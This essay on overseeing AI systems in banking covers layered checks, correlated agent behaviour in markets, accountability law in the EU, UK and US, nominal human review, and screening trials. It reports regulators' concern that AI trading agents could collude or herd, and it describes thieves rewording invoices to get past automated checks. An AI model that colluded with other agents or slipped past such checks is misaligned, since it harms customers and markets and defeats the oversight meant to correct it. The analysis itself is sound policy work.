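A safeguard adds parts that can break and interact with the rest of the system. Perrow describes how engineers added metal plates to the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit late in construction as a safety measure. In 1966 one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. CrowdStrike's product was also a safeguard, and it could crash so many computers because customers had given it deep access to Windows to protect them. In a bank, the most common version of this problem is that checks block correct payments. If either of two checks can block a payment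 and each wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, the pair may block nearly 10% of them. Staff then have to work out which check blocked each payment and why. Backups can also conceal each other's failures. If one check silently stops working, payments continue as before and nobody may notice for months.

People may also do less when they know that someone or something else is checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. Suppose two reviewers would each miss 10% of errors if working alone. If working as a pair makes them less careful and each misses 20%, together they miss 4%, even if their errors are independent. If each misses about 32%, the pair does no better than one careful reviewer. Pairs of people in the flight-simulator experiments by Skitka and colleagues did no better than individuals, which fits this account. The people who build automated checks can slack off too. One team may choose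 a loose threshold because another team's check comes later, while the other team assumes that the earlier check has already caught the worst cases.

Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the maker of its booster rockets advised NASA to launch in unusually cold weather, partly because it expected a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed, but cold stiffens both seals. A bank might likewise respond to a second check by letting its agent make larger payments. If the two checks' failures have a correlation of 0.3, adding the second check cuts the share of missed errors from 10% to 3.7%. But if the average wrong payment becomes 2.7 times as large, the bank loses as much money as it did with one check.

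None of these effects is inevitable. Perrow and Sagan rely mostly on case histories, which can show that a safeguard caused an accident but not how many accidents safeguards have prevented. Their work supports testing a whole set of checks together more strongly than it supports having only one check.

### Where redundancy works

Aviation is a natural counterexample to pessimism about backup systems. Regulators let some twin-engine airliners fly up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport if their type of engine shuts down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours. At that rate, the chance that one of the two engines stops during an eight-hour flight is about 1 in 3,100. If failures are independent, the chance that the other stops within the next three hours is about 1 in 17,000, so both would stop on about one flight in 50 million.

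Airlines and aircraft designers try to keep failures independent, because a single cause has sometimes disabled several systems at once. In 1983, all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet lost their oil after mechanics left the same seals off each of them. The crew restarted one engine and landed in Miami. For long flights over water, the rules now discourage airlines from letting one mechanic do the same job on both engines of a twin-engine jet during the same visit. In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines jet burst and cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which ran close together in the tail. Designers have since paid more attention to keeping such lines apart. The flight controls of the Airbus A320 use two types of computer from different manufacturers, with different processors and separately written software.

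Aviation's success depends on conditions that a bank may not meet. A pilot knows when an engine has stopped, but a check that misses a wrong payment gives no signal. Engine makers have failure rates from millions of hours of flight, while a bank's AI reviewer may change every few months as its supplier releases new models. Banks also face opponents, which engines don't. A thief can keep rewording an invoice until it gets past all the checks, which makes the average miss rate a poor predictor of losses.

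A bank can control some of these conditions. It can plant errors to see which ones the checks miss, retest whenever a supplier changes a model, and find out which data and underlying model each check uses. It can also choose at least one check that the thief's email and the altered record can't influence, such as a call to the phone number on file.

### When many firms' agents react alike

Correlated errors can also affect several firms at once. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the gap is error. But if one bank wrongly refuses someone, other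 banks are less likely to correct for it when their models make the same mistakes.

In financial markets, the danger is that everyone sells at once. Suppose each of 100 funds has a 10% chance of selling on a bad day, so that ten sell on average. If they decide independently, the number usually stays within about three of that average, and buyers can cope. If the correlation between any two funds is 0.3, the average is still ten, but the standard deviation rises from 3 to nearly 17. On most bad days fewer funds sell than before, but on a few days far more do.

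Safeguards at different firms can also react in the same way. During the Flash Crash of 2010, many trading firms used software that paused their trading after a sharp price move, in case the data were faulty or the risk was too great. US regulators found that these pauses removed many buyers from the market when buyers were most needed. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm that set it, and a check on any one firm would have found nothing wrong.

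*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) explained how AI could make such episodes more likely. Jonathan Hall is a former trader and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. He argued that investors move their money to whichever trading models perform best, so people and models with other approaches lose their funding. Once firms agree on the best design and can feed it all the readable data, nobody has much financial reason to pay for an alternative. Prices become more accurate in normal times, but fewer market participants would respond differently to a shock.

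Human limitations are useful in this account because no trader can take in everything. Traders therefore notice different things, and when one is selling, another may see a reason to buy. Hall offered the convergence of AI traders as an intuition and accepted that they might be as diverse as people. The speech also drew on the history of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders, which nearly collapsed in 1998. That example both supports and weakens the argument, since it shows that very clever people can crowd into the same trades without AI.

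Early experiments offer some support for both the hope and the worry. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models into the kind of simulated market that researchers have long used to study people. The models mostly priced the asset close to its fundamental value and showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles, which human traders often create in such markets. But their strategies also varied less than people's did. A market of such agents might therefore avoid some human bubbles but still be vulnerable to a mistake about the asset's fundamental value, because fewer traders would disagree and trade against it.

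The Bank of England's concern grew during 2026. In April, Breeden (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could increase quickly. By late November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was citing recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control individual agents and interacting groups of agents. It also warned that shared technologies and suppliers were tying financial firms more closely together.

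The Financial Policy Committee believes the most important financial functions still make limited use of agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had given an agent broad autonomy. These figures count firms, so they don't show how much money the agents can move, which depends on the size of the firms and what their agents do.

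The Committee's concern extends beyond trading to bank deposits. If customers' agents all respond to the same news about a bank, they could move deposits faster than the bank or its regulators can react. This could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted, which is a problem for the oversight firms normally use. A check that compares each agent's actions with its instructions would pass all of them.

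*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, with the view that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Collusion differs from herding, in which agents make the same trade because they read the situation the same way. Agents that collude hold back from competing, which might keep prices artificially high even on calm days. A circuit breaker would respond to a sharp fall caused by herding, but not to collusion.

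Central banks are now trying to find out how likely herding is. The Bank of England's joint market simulation uses language-model agents as portfolio managers, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in *Project Logos* (2026). A poster for the project lists plans to compare these agents with simpler rule-based ones, identify what makes their behaviour correlated and see whether they amplify stress. The comparison is useful because markets already contain plenty of software that sells when prices fall, and regulators need to know how much language models add to that.

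As a possible remedy, Breeden suggested that the simulations could explore whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives, such as a stable market. A fund would have little reason to adopt such a goal on its own, because an agent that holds back from selling in a crash may lose money to competitors that don't. Regulators would probably have to require it of many firms at once, but prescribing the same objective for all of them could create a new source of correlation among the agents.

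## Who is responsible when oversight fails

When several checks all pass the same wrong payment, the team behind each one can point out that the others passed it too. Somebody still has to answer to the person who lost money, but who that should be depends on what kind of answer the person wants, because "accountability" can mean at least four different things.

### Explaining, correcting, compensating and punishing

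Suppose a self-employed plumber is one of the 20 people whom the imaginary bank wrongly refused. The plumber wanted $10,000 for three years at 12% and had to borrow elsewhere at 18%, which costs about $1,060 more in interest. The plumber might want the bank to explain the refusal, correct it or pay the $1,060, or might want a regulator to punish whoever was at fault.

| | Explain | Correct | Compensate | Take punishment |
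|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who reviewed the refusal | Own reasons, but often not the model's | This refusal, if the bank allows it | No | Yes, including dismissal |
| Automated check | A record of what it compared | Many refusals at once | No | No |
| Named senior manager | Why the bank used the model and how it tested it | The system and all past cases | Only with the bank's money | Yes, including a fine or a ban |

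The officer is closest to the plumber's case but may have followed the model's score without knowing what produced it, and has no power to reopen last year's files. An automated check can keep an exact record and reverse a thousand refusals overnight, but switching it off punishes nobody. The senior manager has the most power to put things right but has probably never seen the plumber's application.

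The organisation nearly always has to pay any compensation. Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and in 2024 the airline in effect argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

A bank that compensates its customers may struggle to recover the money. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, and insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Suppose a bank pays $60,000 a year for a faulty model and owes $1,060 to each of 1,000 wrongly refused applicants. Under that cap, it would pay out $1.06 million and recover at most $60,000 from the supplier.

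### The moral crumple zone

Punishment is the easiest of the four to direct at the wrong person. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

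One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. This was a serious mistake, but they made it partly because of what the designers had chosen to show them.

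Elish's argument concerns the mismatch between a person's share of the control and their share of the blame, so it can hold even when the operator is partly at fault. Testing it on a real case requires asking what the operator could have done and what happened to the people who designed the operator's job.

### The Tempe prosecution

An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe while its safety operator was looking down, and only the operator was criminally charged. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and recommended further investigation of what the operator could have seen. In August 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

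The operator had some control, because the job was to watch the road and an attentive operator would have had time to react. The defence argued that the television show was only playing in the background on one phone while the operator read Uber's internal messages on another. If so, the distraction came partly from the employer, but the operator was still not watching the road.

Uber had much more control than the operator. It disabled the car's factory automatic braking and chose to use one operator instead of two. Federal investigators listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the factors that contributed to the crash.

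Uber also faced some consequences. It settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. Arizona suspended its road tests, and Uber closed its testing operation in the state two months later, but the operator received a criminal conviction. Elish's idea fits this division of consequences better than it fits the operator's conduct, which deserved some of the blame.

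The law of negligence helps explain the difference. In Arizona, criminal negligence requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. Video of someone looking down is fairly direct evidence of that. A decision to remove a second operator may involve several managers, each of whom can give a plausible reason, and prosecutors would have to connect the decision to this death.

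Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In August 2025, a Florida jury considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

### The argument for a named decision-maker

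Some people instead conclude from such cases that every important decision needs a named person responsible for it. If a learning system does something that nobody could have predicted or controlled, it may be unfair to blame anyone. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. Naming a person in advance is one way to close the gap, because that person accepts the responsibility along with the job.

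An Australian tax case gives the argument some legal support. In 2014, the tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter saying that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, interest included. He paid, and the office later told him he still owed the interest. In 2018, a court held, by majority, that he could not rely on the letter as a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest.

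Legislators can fix that problem without assigning an official to every letter. Australia's social security law already treats a computer's decision as one made by the head of the department. The victims of Robodebt won their settlement by suing the government and did not have to find the official responsible for each debt, just as Air Canada's customer did not have to find a responsible employee.

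A named person is more useful for explanation and correction. The plumber can phone an officer, who can look at the tax returns and change the decision. But the officer can do this after the refusal, so the argument supports a good appeals process at least as much as it supports approving every decision in advance.

Uncertainty about liability can lead firms to require more human approvals. The Mills Review, a July 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), considered what happens when a customer's AI agent deals with a bank. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, says the review expects that a firm that can't assign responsibility for losses caused by an outside agent will probably ask a human to confirm every step. These confirmations would settle who bears the loss, whether or not they caught any errors. If the customer is the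 one confirming each step, the customer could become the crumple zone, taking the blame for the agent's errors.

### EU law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

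Whether the rule applies then depends on the word "solely". The EU's Court of Justice considered its meaning in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, and a person whom a lender had refused. SCHUFA told the applicant their score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Otherwise, the lender would have had to explain the score without knowing the method, while SCHUFA, which knew the method, would have had no duty to explain it.

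The court extended the duty to explain in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit assessment had used their data, and that a formula was not enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

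An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", according to EU guidelines quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (AP). Under the draft, real involvement requires that reviewers be able to consider facts the algorithm did not use. For example, they might recognise a suspiciously large sum as a misplaced comma, or contact the person about an empty field. If reviewers cannot consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated, even if a person signs it.

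The draft also covers workload, timing, training and authority, and warns about conflicts of interest. In one example, a company that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. Even if those reviewers had plenty of time and skill, the policyholder would still not get a real review.

An Amsterdam appeals court applied this kind of test to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court considered the staff's involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

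### The AI Act's oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

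High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Software that only detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category, and the high-risk list does not cover share trading. If the imaginary bank operated in the EU, the rule would therefore apply to its lending model, but probably not to the agent that pays its suppliers.

However, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply to systems like the lending model in August 2026, but an amending law adopted in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk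 systems only in October 2026. Even after the new dates, systems already in service will generally be exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. For the plumber, the delay is a problem for a different reason, because for more than a year the main protection will still be a data protection article whose scope depends on the word "solely".

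In ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), the law professor Talia Gillis criticised the draft Act for directing most of its tests at the algorithm alone, even though it requires a human in the decision. A model that treats two groups equally can still lead to unequal decisions if officers trust it more for one group. Using a mathematical model, Gillis and two co-authors showed that hiding a protected characteristic, such as race, from an algorithm can even increase the final disparity when the human decision-maker is biased. Gillis therefore wants organisations to test the person and the software together. The bail experiments support this proposal, because people in them responded differently to the same kind of estimate for black and white defendants.

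The EU has also revised its product liability law to treat software as a product, so people can claim for injury or property damage it causes without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the revised law. It does not cover purely financial losses like the plumber's. For those, a claimant would have to use other law, such as the GDPR's right to compensation for harm caused by a breach of that regulation.

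### The UK's revised rules

The UK has moved from restricting automated decisions towards permitting them with safeguards. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make significant decisions by software alone on most of the usual legal grounds. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

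The rules apply only when no human has played a meaningful part in the decision. For loans, they may differ little from the EU's rules in practice, because an EU lender can often rely on the contract exception and must then give the applicant much the same safeguards.

Under both systems, the plumber loses the specific right to have a person reconsider the refusal if an officer takes a meaningful part in it. A fully automated refusal followed by a careful appeal might therefore serve the plumber better than a refusal approved by a hurried officer, if a court accepted that approval as meaningful.

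### US duties and the model-risk guidance

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision, but it doesn't require a person to review the decision.

Bank supervisors also issued guidance in 2011, known as SR 11-7, which called for capable people, independent of a model's developers, to challenge its assumptions. American Banker's article describes a system in which each model had a named owner and an independent validator. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

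The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the new guidance, says that generative AI and AI agents are left out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. The regulators planned to ask the industry about its use of AI, including agents.

The exclusion is sensible because a validator can test whether a credit score predicts defaults, but it is much harder to validate every sequence of actions an agent might take. American Banker's article accepts that the old framework fitted such systems badly, but criticizes regulators for removing it without a replacement. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a bank may not know who is responsible for an error. The article suggests testing whether a bank could immediately name the individual responsible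 for each agent in its critical processes.

The OCC's November framework for examiners has since filled part of the gap. But the guidance still calls for more formal challenge of an ordinary credit model than of an agent that can move money.

### Senior managers in the UK

UK financial regulation places more responsibility on individuals. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each important part of a firm has a named manager, who must take reasonable steps to prevent regulatory breaches there. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that there is no separate post for AI. Responsibility for an AI system could fall on the head of operations, the head of risk or the manager of the business that uses it, and probably on several of them at once.

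TSB, a British bank, shows how the regime can work after a software failure. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the supplier was ready. Blame matched control better here than in Tempe, because the bank compensated the customers and the manager was fined for his own failure to check.

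AI makes "reasonable steps" harder to define. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves a tool after a successful trial, knowing that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases. The tool cuts average processing time from a month to two days. Outcomes are as good as before for 95% of customers, but the tool fails badly for the other 5%. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, though it considers the point open. If the tool handled 10,000 customers, 500 would have suffered serious harm. Perhaps no individual would deserve punishment, but those customers would still need compensation from the company.

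Some firms have complained that it is unfair to hold managers responsible for systems they do not fully understand. The FCA thinks it is reasonable to expect managers to understand them, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA has a good case, because a manager who cannot understand a system well enough to control it can decline to approve it. That choice is harder when competitors already use the same tool.

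Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent to the Mills Review asked for a different model of accountability. The review considered the current regime robust where people still direct or work closely with AI. It was less sure about systems that act on their own, because a drifting or opaque model can make it difficult to identify who was really in charge.

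Firms want detailed guidance. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee told the FCA to publish, by the end of the year, practical guidance on what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA released examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, including on governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). A month later, the lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples did little to clarify the regulator's expectations. The following week, the FCA set out its approach to AI agents and reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Firms therefore can't blame the agent, but managers still have to guess how much testing is enough.

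### Overall accountability or a human in each loop

The Bank of England and Financial Stability Board officials who questioned the human in the loop in May 2026 thought that having a person oversee individual outputs was inadequate. According to Alexander, they wanted someone to be responsible for the whole process. Financial firms had told the Bank much the same. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants suggested putting more effort into testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do, because agents had made individual approval and the traditional study of a model's inner workings less practical.

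The evidence on approval fatigue supports holding managers responsible rather than reviewers. A person who approves 200 of an AI agent's steps a day will probably miss many of the bad ones. A manager can decide which steps the agent may take, pay for tests and order a shutdown. Firms have an interest in this argument because reviewers cost money.

Other regulators seem less willing to give up human review. In the same month, the European Banking Authority was meeting national regulators to make sure bankers adequately oversee the work they hand to AI, including routine office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

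The two positions partly concern different kinds of accountability. Making a senior manager responsible for the whole process gives regulators someone to question and punish, and gives that manager a reason to prevent failures. It does little for the plumber, who needs somebody with the time and authority to reopen one file. A bank could stop having officers approve each refusal and still keep officers to handle appeals. If it removed both, the manager would still be accountable to the regulator, but applicants would have nobody to appeal to.

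### Nominal review as a shield

A reviewer who never changes a decision can still be valuable to an organisation. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, companies' exaggeration of how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that the phrase reassures people without describing what the human actually does. Green similarly argued that official oversight policies make people comfortable with flawed systems.

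The law can give companies a reason to say that a human is involved in their systems' decisions. As Wilson and colleagues point out, important GDPR protections apply only to decisions made without human involvement. The EU gave companies another reason when it proposed an AI liability law that would have excluded systems in which a human made the final assessment. The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

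The imaginary bank refuses about 5,000 people a year. If an officer spends 20 seconds on each refusal, the work takes about 28 hours a year, and the bank can claim that a person decided every case. A proper review of 20 minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours, so the bank has an incentive to keep reviews short.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software that matched tests to diagnoses, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a doctor to review such refusals. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and was not used to deny care in advance. But a doctor cannot examine a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' approval provided little oversight.

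This is good evidence that nominal review exists, but it does not show that most review is a sham or that organisations usually intend it as one. A bank may sincerely add reviewers after a failure, then give them more files than they can review properly. Reviewers can also catch errors, as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did when they noticed some of the wrong scores and overrode them. Courts have also become less willing to accept nominal review, as the SCHUFA and Uber cases show.

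The charge is strongest when an organisation relies on its reviewers for legal protection but keeps no evidence of what they do. Freshfields reports that the Mills Review calls for firms to decide what reviewers should see and how to record their challenges. Records of disagreement provide some evidence, but a bank could produce them by asking officers to override more decisions. Time per file and results on planted errors are harder to fake. If the bank plants 50 wrong refusals and its officers catch two, it has little basis for telling the plumber that a person checked the decision.

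## Dividing the work between people and automated checks

A bank that can't afford a proper review of every refusal can use software to select which ones people review. Whether this works better than using people or software alone depends on how often each makes mistakes and how serious those mistakes are.

### An invented comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions, 1% of them wrong, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. A human reviewer costs $5 a case (about five minutes at $60 an hour), catches 60% of the errors and never overrides a correct decision. An automated check costs five cents a case, catches 80% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct decisions. Blocking a correct decision costs $100. People who decide cases themselves, without the model, cost $20 a case and get 2% wrong.

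| Arrangement | Staff and software | Correct decisions blocked | Uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| People review everything | $500,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $900,000 |
| The check blocks what it flags | $5,000 | $495,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| People review what the check flags | $33,750 | $0 | $520,000 | $553,750 |
| The same, but the check catches only 30% | $31,250 | $0 | $820,000 | $851,250 |
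| People decide every case | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 | $4,000,000 |

Having people review only the decisions the check flags is the cheapest arrangement, but it misses more errors (520) than full human review (400) or the check alone (200). An error is caught only if the check flags it and a reviewer then recognises it, which happens 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6). The arrangement saves money because reviewers read 5,750 files instead of 100,000 and release the 4,950 correct decisions that the check alone would have blocked.

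The bank could therefore gain a lot by giving reviewers more time for each flagged file. If spending 20 minutes instead of five raised their catch rate from 60% to 90%, the total would fall to $400,000, even though reviews would cost four times as much.

If the check shares the model's weaknesses and catches only 30% of the errors, the total is just 15% lower than with no oversight. The bank can't learn this from either system's accuracy alone, as is also true of two automated checks that miss the same cases.

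Assuming that reviewers never reverse a correct decision is generous, given how many bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode. If reviewers reverse 1% of the correct decisions they read, and each reversal costs $1,000, the cost of reviewing everything rises by $990,000, which makes it far worse than no oversight. The cost of reviewing only the flagged files rises by about $50,000.

### When withdrawal pays

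Returning every decision to people costs seven times as much as flag-and-review in this example, because people are slower and make twice as many errors as the model. But their cost stays the same however bad the model gets, while the cost of flag-and-review rises with the model's error rate, *e*:

$30,000 + $52,375,000 × *e*

This reaches $4 million when *e* is about 7.6%. Above that rate, the bank would do better to let people decide.

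At 7.6%, letting the check block everything it flags would cost about $2 million, still less than withdrawal, because no reviewer could release errors that the check had found. On these figures, withdrawal is cheaper than automatic blocking only above about 18%. But both thresholds assume that the check still catches 80% of the errors, which is optimistic after a failure that it may have helped to let through. If it catches only 30%, withdrawal becomes cheaper at about 5%, with or without reviewers.

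Uncertainty about the error rate can also justify withdrawing the model, as in the earlier example of a bad update. If there is a 20% chance that an update has raised the model's error rate from 1% to 40%, the expected rate is 8.8%. Withdrawal is then better on average than flag-and-review, even though the model is probably fine.

Withdrawal therefore makes most sense as a temporary response to a high or unknown error rate. Auditors found a 20% error rate among the imaginary bank's refusals, which is above all these thresholds.

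### What the sum leaves out

In the example, every error costs the same. Suppose instead that 999 of the 1,000 errors cost $100 each and one costs $900,100. The total is still $1 million, but a check that catches 800 small errors and misses the big one saves only $80,000. The savings then depend mostly on whether the check catches the expensive error, and its average catch rate is a poor guide to that.

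Expected cost is also a poor guide to losses that could destroy a firm. A one-in-1,000 chance of a loss like Knight Capital's $460 million adds $460,000 to the expected cost, but a firm that suffers the loss may not survive long enough to offset it with better outcomes. A hard limit on exposure costs little and is worth having even if the other expected costs and benefits favour light oversight.

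The calculation also leaves out who bears the losses. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, most of the loss may fall on the applicant. If applicants bear $950 of each $1,000, the bank itself loses $50,000 with no oversight and $59,750 with flag-and-review, so checking nothing is cheapest for the bank. This is one reason for regulation. Some protections are also legal rights, such as the right in the EU and UK to obtain human intervention after certain automated decisions. A bank can't refuse an appeal just because it would cost more than the expected error.

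### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for letting software direct human attention comes from medicine. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to either standard screening or screening with AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped radiologists detect cancers in the images.

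The researchers published a safety analysis before the final results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading. Chance could just about explain the difference, but there was no sign that AI support reduced detection. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

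In the whole trial, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' readings by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Standard practice requires 200 readings for 100 examinations, and a 44% cut leaves 112, so roughly one examination in eight got a second reader.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) uses the rate of interval cancers as its main outcome, because a screening programme could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. Interval cancers are those doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference of only about 11 cancers.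 The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, so it narrowly passed.

Sensitivity, the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI support. The second figure comes from 6.4 screen-detected and 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but sensitivity can also rise because screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel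 takes as a sign of real benefit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* stresses that fewer of the interval cancers were advanced or aggressive, but those numbers are small. For example, 38 were stage T2 or above with AI support, compared with 48 without it.

MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can safely concentrate its second readings on high-risk cases. It is weaker evidence for the invented bank's arrangement, in which no person sees an unflagged file, because at least one person read every mammogram in the trial. The trial also can't separate the benefit of sorting the examinations from the benefit of the AI's help in reading them. It doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the software, because no group was screened by AI alone.

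The results also apply only to one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one and found that the share of cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% for screen-detected cancers and stayed at about 45% for interval cancers. The update seems to have been an improvement, but it changed which women would get a second reader. A bank should likewise remeasure how many errors its threshold catches when its supplier updates a model.

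### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing an arrangement in which human review shrinks as a system builds up a record. The state can relax a rule for one company for a limited period, and it has used this power to let AI systems prescribe medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers a Doctronic system that renews existing prescriptions from a list of about 190 common drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a newer pilot, by Nolla Health, that allows AI to issue first prescriptions, but only for skin-applied treatments for adults with acne that isn't severe.

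| Physicians' role | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every prescription in advance | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
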